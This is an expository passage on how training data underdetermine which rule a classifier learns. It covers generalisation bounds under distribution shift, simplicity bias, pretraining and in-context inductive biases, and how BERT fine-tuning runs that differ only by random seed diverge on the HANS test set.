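Aaronson and colleagues offer two ways of describing the relation between the training distribution and the test distribution, which here means the distribution on which the classifier will be used. One is the *weight ratio*, ρ. For each set of inputs that makes up at least a share ε of the test distribution, they divide the set's probability in training by its probability in the test distribution. The smallest result is ρ.

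The ratio converts errors on the test distribution into errors in training. If a rule is wrong on at least a share ε of test inputs, those inputs must have a probability of at least ρ × ε in training, so enough training examples will expose the rule. The number of examples required is roughly proportional to

*D* / (ε × ρ)

with an additional logarithmic factor. *D* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a set of rules is. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with *d* weights, it is *d*.

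Suppose cows on sand and camels on grass each make up 0.1% of the training pictures and 20% of the test pictures, and the other pictures are typical. The weight ratio for ε = 0.2 is then 0.1/20 = 0.005, so the learner needs at least 200 times as many examples as it would if the training and test distributions were the same, which is demanding but possible.

If training contains no cows on sand, the ratio is 0/20 = 0 and the required number of examples is infinite, so the theorem offers no guarantee. This is the usual situation, because nearly any change of setting adds something that training never contained. The red pixel is an extreme case. If the pixel was always red in training and is always yellow in the test, "the pixel is yellow" has a probability of 0 in training and 1 in the test, so the weight ratio is zero even though the cats and dogs are the same. As Aaronson and colleagues point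 out, older bounds that compare whole distributions have a similar weakness, since changing a single pixel can make the measured difference as large as possible.

### Rules that depend on few features

Their other theorem gets around this by ignoring features that don't matter. It applies to inputs with *n* features and to rules that depend on at most *k* of them. Suppose the correct rule is one of these. With enough training examples, it is very likely that every rule of this kind that fits the data has an error rate of at most ε on the test distribution, provided that training and test match on the features that the learned rule and the correct rule use. The other features can change in any way. The required number of examples is roughly proportional to

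(*D* + *k* × log *n*) / ε

where *D* is now the VC dimension of the rules for any fixed choice of *k* features. The term *k* × log *n* is the cost of not knowing in advance which features matter. It grows so slowly that irrelevant features are cheap.

Whether the two rules disagree on an input depends only on the features they use. If those features have the same distribution in training and test, the rules disagree at the same rate in both, and ordinary learning theory limits that rate in training.

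A learned rule can fail on a test even when the correct rule's features keep their distribution. In the red-pixel example, the correct rule depends only on the animal, but the swapped rule also fits every training picture. If the pixel is always yellow in the test, the swapped rule is always wrong, even though the mix of cats and dogs hasn't changed. This doesn't violate the theorem, because the swapped rule uses the pixel, whose distribution has changed. Two rules that fit the same data can therefore have guarantees that cover different test distributions.

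Limiting rules to one feature excludes the swapped rule and leaves "cat or dog". The limit doesn't help with the cows, since "animal" and "background" use one feature each. The guarantee covers a test set full of cows on beaches if the learned rule is "animal", but if the rule is "background", it covers only test sets in which animals and backgrounds occur together as they did in training. Matching the distribution of each feature separately isn't enough. In the example with normal distributions, lowering the correlation between *a* and *g* from 0.999 to 0 leaves the distribution of each unchanged but raises the disagreement rate from 1.4% to 50%.

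Aaronson and colleagues also combine the two theorems, so that the relevant features need only overlap, with a weight ratio of at least ρ, instead of matching exactly. When no rule fits perfectly, their proof starts from the fact that two rules with training error rates *a* and *b* disagree on at most *a* + *b* of the training distribution. The rules therefore disagree on at most (*a* + *b*)/ρ of the test distribution, or ε if that is larger. If both rules have 1% error, (*a* + *b*)/ρ is 4% at a ratio of 0.5. At a ratio of 0.005 it is 400%, so the bound allows disagreement on every test example.

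The theorem depends on what counts as a feature. A rule that uses one feature may use hundreds if the same data are described with different features. A version of the theorem avoids this problem by applying to rules that depend on a few directions in the input space, where a direction can be any weighted combination of features. But the number of examples needed can then grow in proportion to *n* rather than log *n*.

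### From California to Texas

Aaronson and colleagues used American census survey data from 2024 to test how the number of features affects a classifier's performance in a new place. They trained linear classifiers on people in California to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested them on 58,797 people in Texas. Each person had 711 columns of data, only 287 of which came from the features normally used for this task. A penalty on the weights set many of them to zero. The researchers tried 17 penalty strengths, each on five random splits of the Californians into training and held-out sets. Scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for high and low earners.

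| Columns used (average) | Held-out Californians | Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

From 102 columns upwards, the held-out scores differ by about 0.2 points, about as much as each score varied between splits. But accuracy in Texas falls by more than nine points. A developer with only Californian data would have no good reason to prefer 102 columns to 702.

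Classifiers that used fewer columns tended to do better in Texas, but this association does not test the theorem. Aaronson and colleagues measured how much each column's distribution differed between the states. The largest difference among the columns in use rose at about the point where accuracy in Texas began to fall. They did not measure whether the columns' joint distribution matched between the states, as the theorem requires, and nobody knows which features the correct rule would use. The data preparation may also have contributed to the fall in accuracy, because columns for categories found only in California contained only zeros for Texans. Using too few columns also reduced accuracy, since classifiers with eight columns did worse in both states than those with 102.

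### Why the tails come apart

A held-out test averages over a random sample of inputs, but people often use a classifier's score to pick the few inputs that score highest, such as the best candidates for a job. Lewis (2014), in *Why the tails come apart*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains why two measures that agree closely overall tend to have different top scorers. For example, tennis players with fast serves tend to be good, but the fastest servers are not the best players.

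The explanation is geometric. On a scatter plot of two correlated scores, the points form a rough ellipse that slopes upwards. The closer the correlation, the narrower the ellipse, but its upper end is rounded. The point furthest to the right is therefore not the highest point. If both scores are normal with correlation *r*, an input that is *t* standard deviations above average on one score is on average *r* × *t* above average on the other. The expected gap, (1 − *r*) × *t*, grows in proportion to *t*. At *r* = 0.5, an input at +4 on one score is expected to be at only +2 on the other. (The essay calls this quantity "R-square", but the calculation is correct for *r* itself.)

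The number of candidates matters too. *Why the tails come apart* gives an example in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are independent. If ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, about 500 are three above. The ten are probably close to average in conscientiousness, but a few of the 500 are likely to be far above average, and the richest person will probably be one of those few.

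The same thing happens when two classifiers each select their top-scoring inputs. With a correlation of 0.9, the inputs that one classifier selects overlap with the other's selection as follows:

| Each classifier selects | Share of one selection that is also in the other |
|---|---|
| top half | 86% |
| top 10% | 69% |
| top 1% | 54% |
| top 0.1% | 44% |

Selection can also make two scores look negatively correlated when they are positively correlated overall. A reader commented under the essay that if a diagonal line cuts off the upper right corner of the scatter plot, the points beyond the line appear to show this pattern. For example, if a school admits pupils with similar total test scores, those who are better at mathematics will tend to be worse at verbal questions, although the two abilities go together in the whole population.

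The classifiers can still agree on the class of the selected inputs. As long as the correlation holds, an input with a very high cow-likeness score will usually have a high grassiness score as well, so both rules will label it "cow". In the normal model, selecting the highest scores makes opposite labels rarer. Opposite labels require more than a difference in how the rules rank the highest-scoring inputs.

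Alexander (2018) makes a similar point in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*. He imagines two people who have learned slightly different meanings of "happiness" from the same examples. They agree that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea but disagree about whether Finland is happier than Costa Rica. He doubts that an ellipse is the right picture for larger differences, such as those between moral theories, because an outcome that is ideal under one theory can be abhorrent under another. He compares moral theories to railway lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track between Balboa Park and West Oakland, then run to opposite ends of the map.

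Selection can lead to the place where the lines split. Suppose 999 inputs in 1,000 are typical, with standard normal scores and a correlation of 0.999 between *a* and *g*. The remaining one is of an uncovered kind. Its *g* is unrelated to its *a*, and its *a* is spread out twice as widely. If someone keeps only the inputs whose *a* is above a threshold, the result depends on the threshold:

| Keep inputs with *a* above | Share of kept inputs that are of the uncovered kind | Kept inputs on which the rules disagree |
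|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 42% | 21% |
| 5 | 96% | 48% |

Mild selection removes borderline cases, so the rules agree more often at first. Stricter selection removes typical inputs faster than inputs of a kind that training never included, until almost all that remain are of the second kind. The rules give opposite labels to about half of these. A random held-out test of 10,000 inputs would contain about ten inputs of this kind, and probably none with a score above 4.

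These figures assume that the scores of uncovered inputs vary more than those of covered inputs. If both varied equally, uncovered inputs would make up 0.1% of the kept inputs at every threshold, so selection would not favour them. Whether their scores vary more in practice depends on the classifier. The training data do little to settle this, because they do not directly limit the scores of inputs unlike any they contain.

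## What makes a learner settle on one rule

Many rules can fit the same training data, but each training run produces only one classifier. Which rule it follows depends partly on the learner, including how it adjusts its weights and what it learned in any earlier training. The data also affects the choice among rules that fit, because examples that two rules fit equally well can still make one of them much easier to learn.

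### Simple features come first

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues built a version of the cow problem in which they controlled both features. Each image shows a handwritten digit and a photograph of a vehicle, one above the other. In the first class, the digit is a zero and the vehicle is a car. In the second, the digit is a one and the vehicle is a truck. A classifier can get every training image right from the digit alone, the vehicle alone, or both.

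They trained four standard image-recognition networks on 50,000 such images. They then shuffled either the digits or the vehicles across the test images, so that a zero might appear with a truck. Shuffling the vehicles left the networks' outputs practically unchanged, while shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. All four relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle. Yet one of these architectures, when trained on the vehicles alone, told cars from trucks 95.4% of the time.

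Researchers call the tendency to fit data with simple rules *simplicity bias*. Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. If cows score above zero on a feature and camels below zero, the boundary needs one piece. If the classes alternate in five bands along the feature, it needs four.

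Shah and colleagues built artificial data with one simple feature, which separates the classes with a single cut, and 49 complex features, whose values fall into five bands that alternate between the classes. Each feature determines the label by itself. Three different types of network learned only the simple feature, as did a wide network given 249 complex features and one simple one. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy, so the complex features were not too hard for them to learn.

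The bias was strong enough to lower accuracy on ordinary tests. In another data set, the simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each of the seven-band features predicted it perfectly. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on held-out examples, even after a search over four training settings. They scored 100% when the data did not include the simple feature.

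### Why training stops at the first good rule

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which starts from small random weights and repeatedly adjusts each one slightly to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the outputs are from the labels. Shah and colleagues prove that, in a small network, this procedure produces a classifier that depends almost entirely on the simple feature.

Their network has *k* units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the features and applies ReLU, which keeps a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The network multiplies each unit's output by a fixed number, 1/√*k* for about half of the units and −1/√*k* for the rest, and adds up the results. Suppose a positive total means "cow". The first feature is 1 for cows and −1 for camels. The second is 0 for camels and either 1 or −1, with equal probability, for cows. Either feature is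 enough to determine the label, and all the others are noise.

1. At the start, the total is close to zero for every example, so all examples pull on the weights about equally hard.
2. Consider the first feature's weight in a unit with a positive multiplier. Cows pull it up, because a higher weight raises the unit's output when the feature is 1. Camels also pull it up, because a higher weight lowers the unit's output when the feature is −1. Since all the pulls have the same direction, the weight grows quickly. In units with a negative multiplier, all the pulls point down.
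3. On the second feature's weight, cows with a value of 1 pull one way and cows with a value of −1 pull the other way. Camels have a value of 0 and exert no pull. The pulls nearly cancel, so the weight stays close to its random starting value.
4. The theorem uses the hinge loss, under which an example stops pulling once its total is at least 1 on the correct side of zero. The first weight ends up at about 2/√*k* in size. A cow then activates the *k*/2 units with positive multipliers, each of which contributes 2/√*k* × 1/√*k* = 2/*k*, for a total of 1. The loss is now almost zero, and training has little left to correct.

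With *d* features, the first weight ends up roughly √*d* times as large as the second. Other common losses never reach zero, but their pull fades in the same way. Under the logistic loss, which most classifiers use, an example with a total of 5 on the correct side pulls about 1.3% as hard as it did at the start. The network must then learn a complex feature from the very weak pulls of examples it already classifies correctly.

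This also explains why such a classifier can be confident about a case the training data doesn't cover, such as the cow on the beach. Its confidence depends only on the simple feature, so it doesn't fall when every other feature indicates a different label.

Gradient descent may not be the only cause of the bias toward simple rules. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes the bias as present before training. Far more settings of a network's weights produce simple functions than complex ones, so a network with random weights probably computes a simple function. Both explanations could be true, and either would make a learner more likely to settle on a simple rule that fits the examples.

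The evidence for such an extreme bias comes mostly from artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations used constructed data sets because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. They provide such a definition and establish the bias for networks with a single hidden layer. In real photographs, it is much harder to compare how many cuts "cow" and "grass" need.

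### Features that are easy to read

A more practical measure is how easily a feature can be read from an untrained network. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, passed synthetic images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours through networks with random weights. They then fitted a linear classifier, called a decoder, to identify each feature from the activity in the upper layers. Colour was the easiest to decode, then shape, then texture. The decoder identified colour perfectly from the last of the layers that scan the image for local patterns.

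Next they trained networks on images in which two features always went together (every triangle might be red, for example) while the third varied freely. When colour and shape both determined the label, they could decode colour almost perfectly from the trained network's activity, but shape much less well. When shape and texture determined it, shape was easier to decode than texture. The order was the same as in the untrained networks, and it held for both architectures they tried. In some layers the less decodable feature was even harder to decode than before training, although it predicted the label perfectly.

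A decoder shows only what information a network's activity contains, and a network can represent a feature without using it to answer. The shuffling test of Shah and colleagues measures more directly whether a network relies on a feature. The two experiments still support the same conclusion.

Hermann and Lampinen also tested whether a network would favour an easy feature over a more accurate one. Their inputs were lists of 32 ones and zeros. The first half of each list contained an easy feature, which a linear classifier could read, and the second half contained a hard one, which required a network with a hidden layer. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy one did, from 50% (chance) to 100%. In some cases, the network suppressed the hard feature in favour of an easier one that predicted the label less well. Easy features also led to more similar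 internal representations across training runs, which is one reason why repeated runs can share a mistake. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) used similar images, some with two objects whose relation could serve as a feature, and reported that learning order and position also influence the learned representations.

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) applied the idea to photographs of faces as well as artificial shapes, using deep neural networks (DNNs). In its training sets, several cues all agreed with the label. The networks were then tested on images in which the cues disagreed, to see which one they had followed. Three very different architectures preferred cues in the same order. Colour was a strong cue for the artificial shapes. For faces, ethnicity came first, then gender, then age. So if the older people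 in a training set mostly had one skin colour and the younger people another, a classifier meant to estimate age could end up sorting faces by skin colour.

None of the three facial cues fully accounted for the networks' perfect accuracy on faces whose cues agreed. The paper suggests that the networks also used a fourth, unlabelled cue. Researchers who list candidate rules in advance can easily omit the one the network learns.

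### What pretraining changes

Developers pretrain many classifiers on a large general collection of data, such as text from the web, and then fine-tune them on labelled examples for a particular task. Pretraining can change both which features are easy to read and which of those features the network relies on.

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, separated these two effects. They tested 13 versions of the language model RoBERTa. They had trained twelve themselves, on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and the other was the published model, trained on about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each version on 20 tasks in which a linguistic rule and a rule about the surface of the text both fitted every sentence. In one task, every sentence in the first class had a main verb ending in "ing" and contained the word "the", and no other sentence had either feature.

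To see which rule a model had learned, the researchers tested it on sentences where the two rules disagreed, built from different templates than the training sentences. They also ran control tasks in which only one feature predicted the label. Most versions of the model, including many with little pretraining, passed the controls, so they could detect both kinds of feature. But when the training data were fully ambiguous, every version pretrained on 1 billion words or fewer mainly learned the surface rule. Only the published model showed a consistent preference for the linguistic rule, and even that model often followed the surface one.

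Warstadt and colleagues then replaced a small part of the ambiguous training set with examples that fitted only the linguistic rule. The more pretraining a model had, the fewer of these examples it needed to settle on that rule.

| Words of pretraining | Share of disambiguating examples at which the linguistic rule overtook the surface rule |
|---|---|
| 1 million | never fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
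| 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | already in transition at 0% |

0.1% of 10,000 training sentences is ten sentences. In principle, one correctly labelled counterexample is enough to eliminate the surface rule, but a network large enough to memorise ten exceptions can still learn "the surface rule, except for these ten sentences". Whether ten examples are enough therefore depends on whether the surface rule with its exceptions is easier for the network to learn than the linguistic rule.

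Most models used the linguistic rule when the competing surface rule was based on sentence length, but preferred the surface rule when it was based on capital letters. Pretraining had therefore not given them a uniform preference for meaning over form.

### Two rules in one prompt

A language model can also classify inputs without further training. The user puts some labelled examples in the prompt, followed by a new input, and the model continues the pattern. A prompt holds few examples, so more than one rule is likely to fit them.

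Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, showed sixteen examples, eight for each label, to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. In one set, every text labeled 1 was a positive film review and every text labeled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for either the sentiment or the topic. They tested the models on 1,200 texts where the two rules gave different answers, such as positive restaurant reviews.

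Both versions of GPT-3 strongly favoured sentiment over topic, length, punctuation and the presence of particular words. They differed on tasks with pairs of texts. The original GPT-3 tended to use surface features, such as whether both texts contained the same words. The other version, text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, used the meaning, such as whether the first text implied the second. Si and colleagues suggest that this further training may have included similar tasks. Neither version showed a clear preference on comments that could be toxic or not.

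They also tried to steer the models towards the less favoured rule. At first, 30.5% of text-davinci-002's answers matched that rule on average. When eight of the sixteen examples contradicted the model's usual rule, the figure rose by 21.1 points to 51.6%, about chance level. A learner that considered only rules fitting every example would have dropped the usual rule after one such example. Adding a short explanation after each example worked better, raising the figure by 33.8 points.

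When the intended rule was whether a text came from a government document or a work of fiction, replacing the labels 0 and 1 with words that described those sources raised the match with that rule from 28.7% to 95.5%. The same change slightly lowered the match when the rule concerned length or shared words. Si and colleagues note that the models may be recognising a familiar task in the examples more than learning a new one.

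Si and colleagues ran their tests in January 2023 on two models that OpenAI has since retired. The results show that instruction training can reverse a model's preference between two rules, so a preference measured in one model doesn't reliably predict the preferences of its successors. Repeating the measurement on a newer model takes sixteen examples and a batch of inputs on which the two rules disagree.

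### Variety in the training data

The experiments so far vary the learner or the features. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) kept the task and the learner fixed and varied how diverse the training data were. They trained networks from scratch on a pattern puzzle. Most had the same design as GPT-2 Small, a transformer (the architecture behind today's large language models).

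Each puzzle shows one example of a pattern and then the start of a second example of the same pattern. After "pen cup pen, hat key" the answer is "hat", because the pattern is ABA. After "pen cup cup, hat key" it is "key", because the pattern is ABB. The real puzzles use arbitrary symbols in place of words. The intended rule is to check which of the first two words the third one matches, and use that to choose between the last two.

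Li and Webb then made this ambiguous through what they call role-token bias, the share of the vocabulary that fills only one role in training. At 100% bias, half of the words appear only in role A and the other half only in role B. A network can then identify the pattern from the third word alone, without comparing words, because an A-word there means ABA and a B-word means ABB. For the test, Li and Webb swapped the roles. In "cup pen cup, key hat" the right answer is "key", but a network that had learned "cup" as a B-word would take the pattern for ABB and answer "hat".

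With a vocabulary of 100 words, networks scored close to 100% on ordinary held-out puzzles at every level of bias, but their scores on the swapped puzzles fell as the bias increased. With 10,000 words, they solved the swapped puzzles at every level of bias, even when the bias was 100%.

The second result matters most for ambiguous data. At 100% bias, both rules fit every example with either vocabulary, so the puzzles are equally ambiguous. The large vocabulary probably makes the shortcut harder to learn, because a network must memorise the role of every word to use it. That means 100 facts for the small vocabulary and 10,000 for the large one, while the comparison works for any vocabulary.

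Li and Webb also looked for the comparison rule inside the networks. They took the average difference in internal activity between ABA and ABB puzzles, added it at the third word of an ABA puzzle, and checked whether the network then gave the ABB answer. With the small vocabulary, this worked in 98% of cases at zero bias and in almost none at full bias. A plain network without attention, the mechanism transformers use to relate positions in a text, showed the same pattern, so the result did not depend on the transformer design.

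The length of training mattered too. With a vocabulary of only 50 words and no role-token bias, the standard network reached 95% accuracy without responding to the intervention, and began to respond only after about 6.5 times as many steps. A much smaller network, with two layers instead of twelve, responded in 96% of cases as soon as it became accurate. Li and Webb think the small network lacked the capacity for the statistical solution that the large one found first. Weight decay and the random seed can also change which rule a network learns.

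In Shah and colleagues' theorem, training stops once the first adequate rule has removed the loss. Here, a network's internal method changed long after its answers had become accurate, so a good held-out score does not show that the rule is final. But these were small networks trained on artificial puzzles, and Li and Webb say it is unclear how the process works in large models trained on mixed data. Large pretrained models contain similar components for recognising patterns, but apply the patterns using additional components that the small networks did not develop.

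### Simple in which vocabulary

Goodman's argument about "grue" and "bleen" implies that which rule is simplest depends on which words are basic, so "choose the simplest rule that fits" is not a general answer to ambiguity.

Aaronson and colleagues reply that experience comes already divided into features, such as separate channels for sight and sound, and that a rule is simple if it uses few of them. In their version of the puzzle, each object has two features, the time *t* and a feature *e* that is 1 for emeralds and 0 for sapphires. The rule "green if *e* is 1" uses one feature. The grue rule gives the same answers before some time *T* and the opposite answers afterwards, so it needs both features and is less simple.

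Aaronson and colleagues also count directions, because the choice of features can be arbitrary and the first layer of a neural network often mixes them. Suppose we describe the cow pictures by the sum and difference of cow-likeness and grassiness, *u* = *a* + *g* and *v* = *a* − *g*. The rule "animal", which was *a* > 0, becomes *u* + *v* > 0. It now uses two features, but it still depends on a single direction on the map, and rotating the axes can't change that.

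Neural networks can have a bias of this kind. Shah and colleagues randomly rotated their artificial data by default, which spread the simple feature over all the inputs. The networks still learned that feature and ignored the others.

Counting directions gives the same ranking when the axes are rotated, but Goodman's change of vocabulary is not a rotation. Let *e*′ be a feature that is 1 for emeralds before *T* and for sapphires afterwards. In terms of *t* and *e*′, the grue rule is "green if *e*′ is 1", which depends on one direction, while the ordinary rule needs both *t* and *e*′, so the ranking reverses, as Goodman said it would. The reply by Aaronson and colleagues therefore works only with their first assumption, that some features are given and *e*′ is not among them. That assumption is reasonable for a camera, because nobody chose its pixels to make a rule look simple. It is harder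 to defend for a feature such as "risk of reoffending", which people had to invent.

What makes a particular learner settle on one rule can be measured. A network's architecture and earlier training determine what it can easily express, much as a person's history determines which words are entrenched. Two networks can differ in this respect, so they may learn different rules from the same examples.

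### Tasks that need a complex rule

A preference for simple rules is useful only if the intended rule is simple. In their 2022 paper on underspecification, Teney and colleagues note that a classifier for animals should usually rely on shape and ignore colour or texture, but that the opposite makes sense for traffic signs. The photographs alone do not determine which features the learner should use.

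Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, tested the preference for simplicity itself. Earlier work had traced much of it to ReLU, the activation function in the network described above. An activation function turns a unit's weighted sum into its output. They used an outer training process to search for the activation function that gave the best accuracy on held-out data, and an inner process to train a new network with each candidate. To measure complexity, they drew straight lines between pairs of training examples and added up how much the network's output rose and fell along each line.

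On four standard sets of small images, the search barely improved on ReLU. When it started from ReLU, it ended with a smooth variant very close to one practitioners already use. The paper concludes that the usual bias towards simplicity is close to the best available for classifying images.

The result changed when the networks had to output the class as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven, instead of choosing among ten classes. The pictures and correct answers stayed the same, but the new activation functions now gave clearly better accuracy, and networks using them computed more complex functions. A function that outputs one number has to jump between values as the picture changes, and ReLU networks don't easily learn sharp jumps.

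Tables of data pose a similar difficulty, because a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer completely. On 16 such data sets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. Learned activation functions closed the gap. The best complexity varied between data sets, and a simple function was still best for some.

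In experiments on shortcut learning, different activation functions led networks to rely on different features of the same images. A developer could therefore use the activation function to influence which fitting rule a network learns, but would still have to know which rule was wanted. Complexity alone doesn't identify the wanted rule either. On one of the image sets, networks with ReLU and networks with learned activation functions reached different accuracies at the same measured complexity, so they must have differed in some way the measure doesn't capture.

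## Training runs that match on the test and differ outside it

Researchers can find out which rules a training procedure produces by running it many times and changing only the random seed. If the runs classify the same example differently, the procedure can produce more than one rule.

### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before, to classify pairs of sentences. The correct label is "entailment" if the second sentence must be true when the first is, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" otherwise. "You outwitted me" followed by "You have never outwitted me" is a contradiction. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and learned from the same labelled sentence pairs, a collection called MNLI. They differed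 only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of the small classifier that turns BERT's output into a label.

The copies each classified between 83.6% and 84.8% of 9,815 held-out pairs correctly. Two classifiers that are each wrong on about 16% of cases can disagree on up to 32%, but two copies disagreed on only 6.9% on average. All 100 copies were right about 6,526 of the pairs, and all 100 were wrong about another 526.

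McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that researchers had built to expose shortcuts. One such shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. It often works, but it fails when the words change roles. On swaps of subject and object, accuracy ran from 0.0% to 66.2%. Four other constructions also break the shortcut:

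| Construction | First sentence | Second sentence, which does not follow | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The doctor visited the lawyer | The lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists | The artists saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised | The author saw the judge | 9% | 67% | 33% |
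| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge | The athlete saw the judge | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor | The student stopped the doctor | 0% | 4% | 1% |

HANS merges "contradiction" and "neutral" into one label, so guessing would score 50%.

Random errors on individual sentences can't explain the spread in scores on swaps. If every copy had the same 19% chance of getting each swap right, independently of the others, scores on as few as 100 sentences would have a standard deviation of about 4 points. The actual standard deviation was 17 points. A copy that got one swap right therefore tended to get others right too, as we would expect if the copies had learned different ways of handling word order.

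All 100 copies failed on passive sentences that did not imply the second sentence. They were nearly always right when the passive did imply it, so they were answering "entailment" to both kinds. Comparing the runs with one another would not have revealed this failure, because they all shared it.

No copy had fully learned the intended rule, since even 66% is only modestly better than guessing. MNLI isn't perfectly ambiguous. In one of the 526 pairs that every copy got wrong, the second sentence reuses most of the first one's words but swaps two names, so the shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues suspect that training can end at many sets of weights that do about equally well on the training objective, and that the starting weights and the order of examples determine which one a run reaches.

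### Separate basins

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested that idea on the same 100 copies. One can picture every possible setting of a network's weights as a place on a map, with the loss as the height of the ground. Training moves downhill and may end in one of several valleys, which researchers call basins. To see whether two trained copies A and B shared a basin, they mixed the weights,

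α × A + (1 − α) × B

and measured the loss on ordinary held-out pairs as α went from 0 to 1. A ridge separates the copies if the loss of a mixture rises above the same mixture of their two losses. Suppose A has a loss of 0.4, B has a loss of 0.5 and an equal blend has a loss of 0.9. The barrier at that point is 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45.

They compared the five copies that did best when the word-overlap shortcut fails with the five that did worst. No ridge separated the best copies from one another or the worst copies from one another, but a ridge usually separated a good copy from a bad one. They then defined the distance between two copies as the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between them, and used only these distances to sort the copies into two groups. A copy's group predicted its accuracy on HANS far better than the sharpness of its valley did, although some researchers associate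 flat valleys with good generalisation.

The copies in the larger basin relied more on sentence structure. They did better on swaps but made more errors from a different shortcut, which assumes that a sentence implies every complete clause inside it. A classifier using this shortcut would conclude from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept. The copies in the smaller basin treated a sentence more like an unordered set of words.

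On a second task, recognising questions that mean the same thing, models near the border between the basins sometimes drifted into the larger one as training continued, while those near the centre of either basin moved further in. Longer training would therefore not have moved every run to the larger basin, and the rule a model ends up with may be visible early in training.

Accuracy on the ordinary test was distributed differently in the two basins, so it reflected some of the difference between them. These findings may be specific to text. Earlier work on image classifiers had mostly found that repeated runs reach a single basin, if networks that differ only in the order of their units are treated as the same.

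In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Brown, Godfrey and colleagues located the layers where the copies diverge. They joined the early layers of one copy to the late layers of another and measured accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs. Joining a good copy and a bad one barely reduced accuracy until about three quarters of the layers came from the first copy, after which accuracy dropped sharply. Joining two good copies or two bad ones barely reduced accuracy at any depth. So the copies seem to build similar features in their early layers and use them differently near the end.

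### Brackets that balance and brackets that nest

MNLI is messy, and nobody can list all the rules that fit it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built a task with two rules that fit the training examples perfectly. The classifier reads a string of opening and closing brackets and answers "true" or "false". The *equal-count* rule answers "true" if the string has as many opening as closing brackets. The *nested* rule also requires every closing bracket to pair with its own earlier opening bracket.

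| String | Equal-count rule | Nested rule | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | true | true | yes |
| `(()(` | false | false | yes |
| `())(` | true | false | no |

The last string has two brackets of each kind, but its first three symbols include two closing brackets and only one opening bracket, so it is not nested. The rules disagree only on strings like this, which have equal counts but are not nested, because every nested string has equal counts. Of the 1,048,576 strings of twenty brackets, 184,756 have equal counts, and 16,796 of those are nested. The rules therefore disagree on 167,960 strings, or 16% of the total, and Li and colleagues left all of them out of training.

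Half of the 200,000 distinct training strings were nested, and the other half had unequal counts. Strings had up to 40 brackets, and each model went through the whole set five times in shuffled order. The models were small transformers, the largest with about 153,000 weights. The researchers varied

- the number of layers (one, two or three);
- the number of attention heads in each layer (two or four), a head being a component that decides how much weight to give each earlier position;
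- the strength of weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step (zero, 0.001 or 0.01).

For each of the 18 combinations, they trained 15 models, using five sets of starting weights and three orderings of the data, for a total of 270.

Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the ordinary kinds. Li and colleagues then tested each one on 1,000 strings that had equal counts but were not nested, scoring the answers by the nested rule. A model that follows the nested rule answers "false" to all of them and scores 100%, while one that follows the equal-count rule scores 0%.

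| Layers | Models | Exactly 0% (equal-count) | First-symbol group | 90% or more (close to nested) | Any other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 18 | 0 | 11 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 75 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 0 | 13 | 72 |

The researchers plotted the models so that those with similar answers were close together. They saw an equal-count cluster, a nested cluster and a small third cluster that they had not designed into the task.

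### The first-symbol group

The 18 models in the third cluster gave nearly identical answers to the unfamiliar strings. They answered "true" if the string began with an opening bracket and "false" otherwise, which gave them a score of about 55%. Half of all equal-count strings begin with a closing bracket, and none of those is nested. For strings of twenty brackets, the two main rules differ on 167,960, of which 92,378 (55%) begin with a closing bracket.

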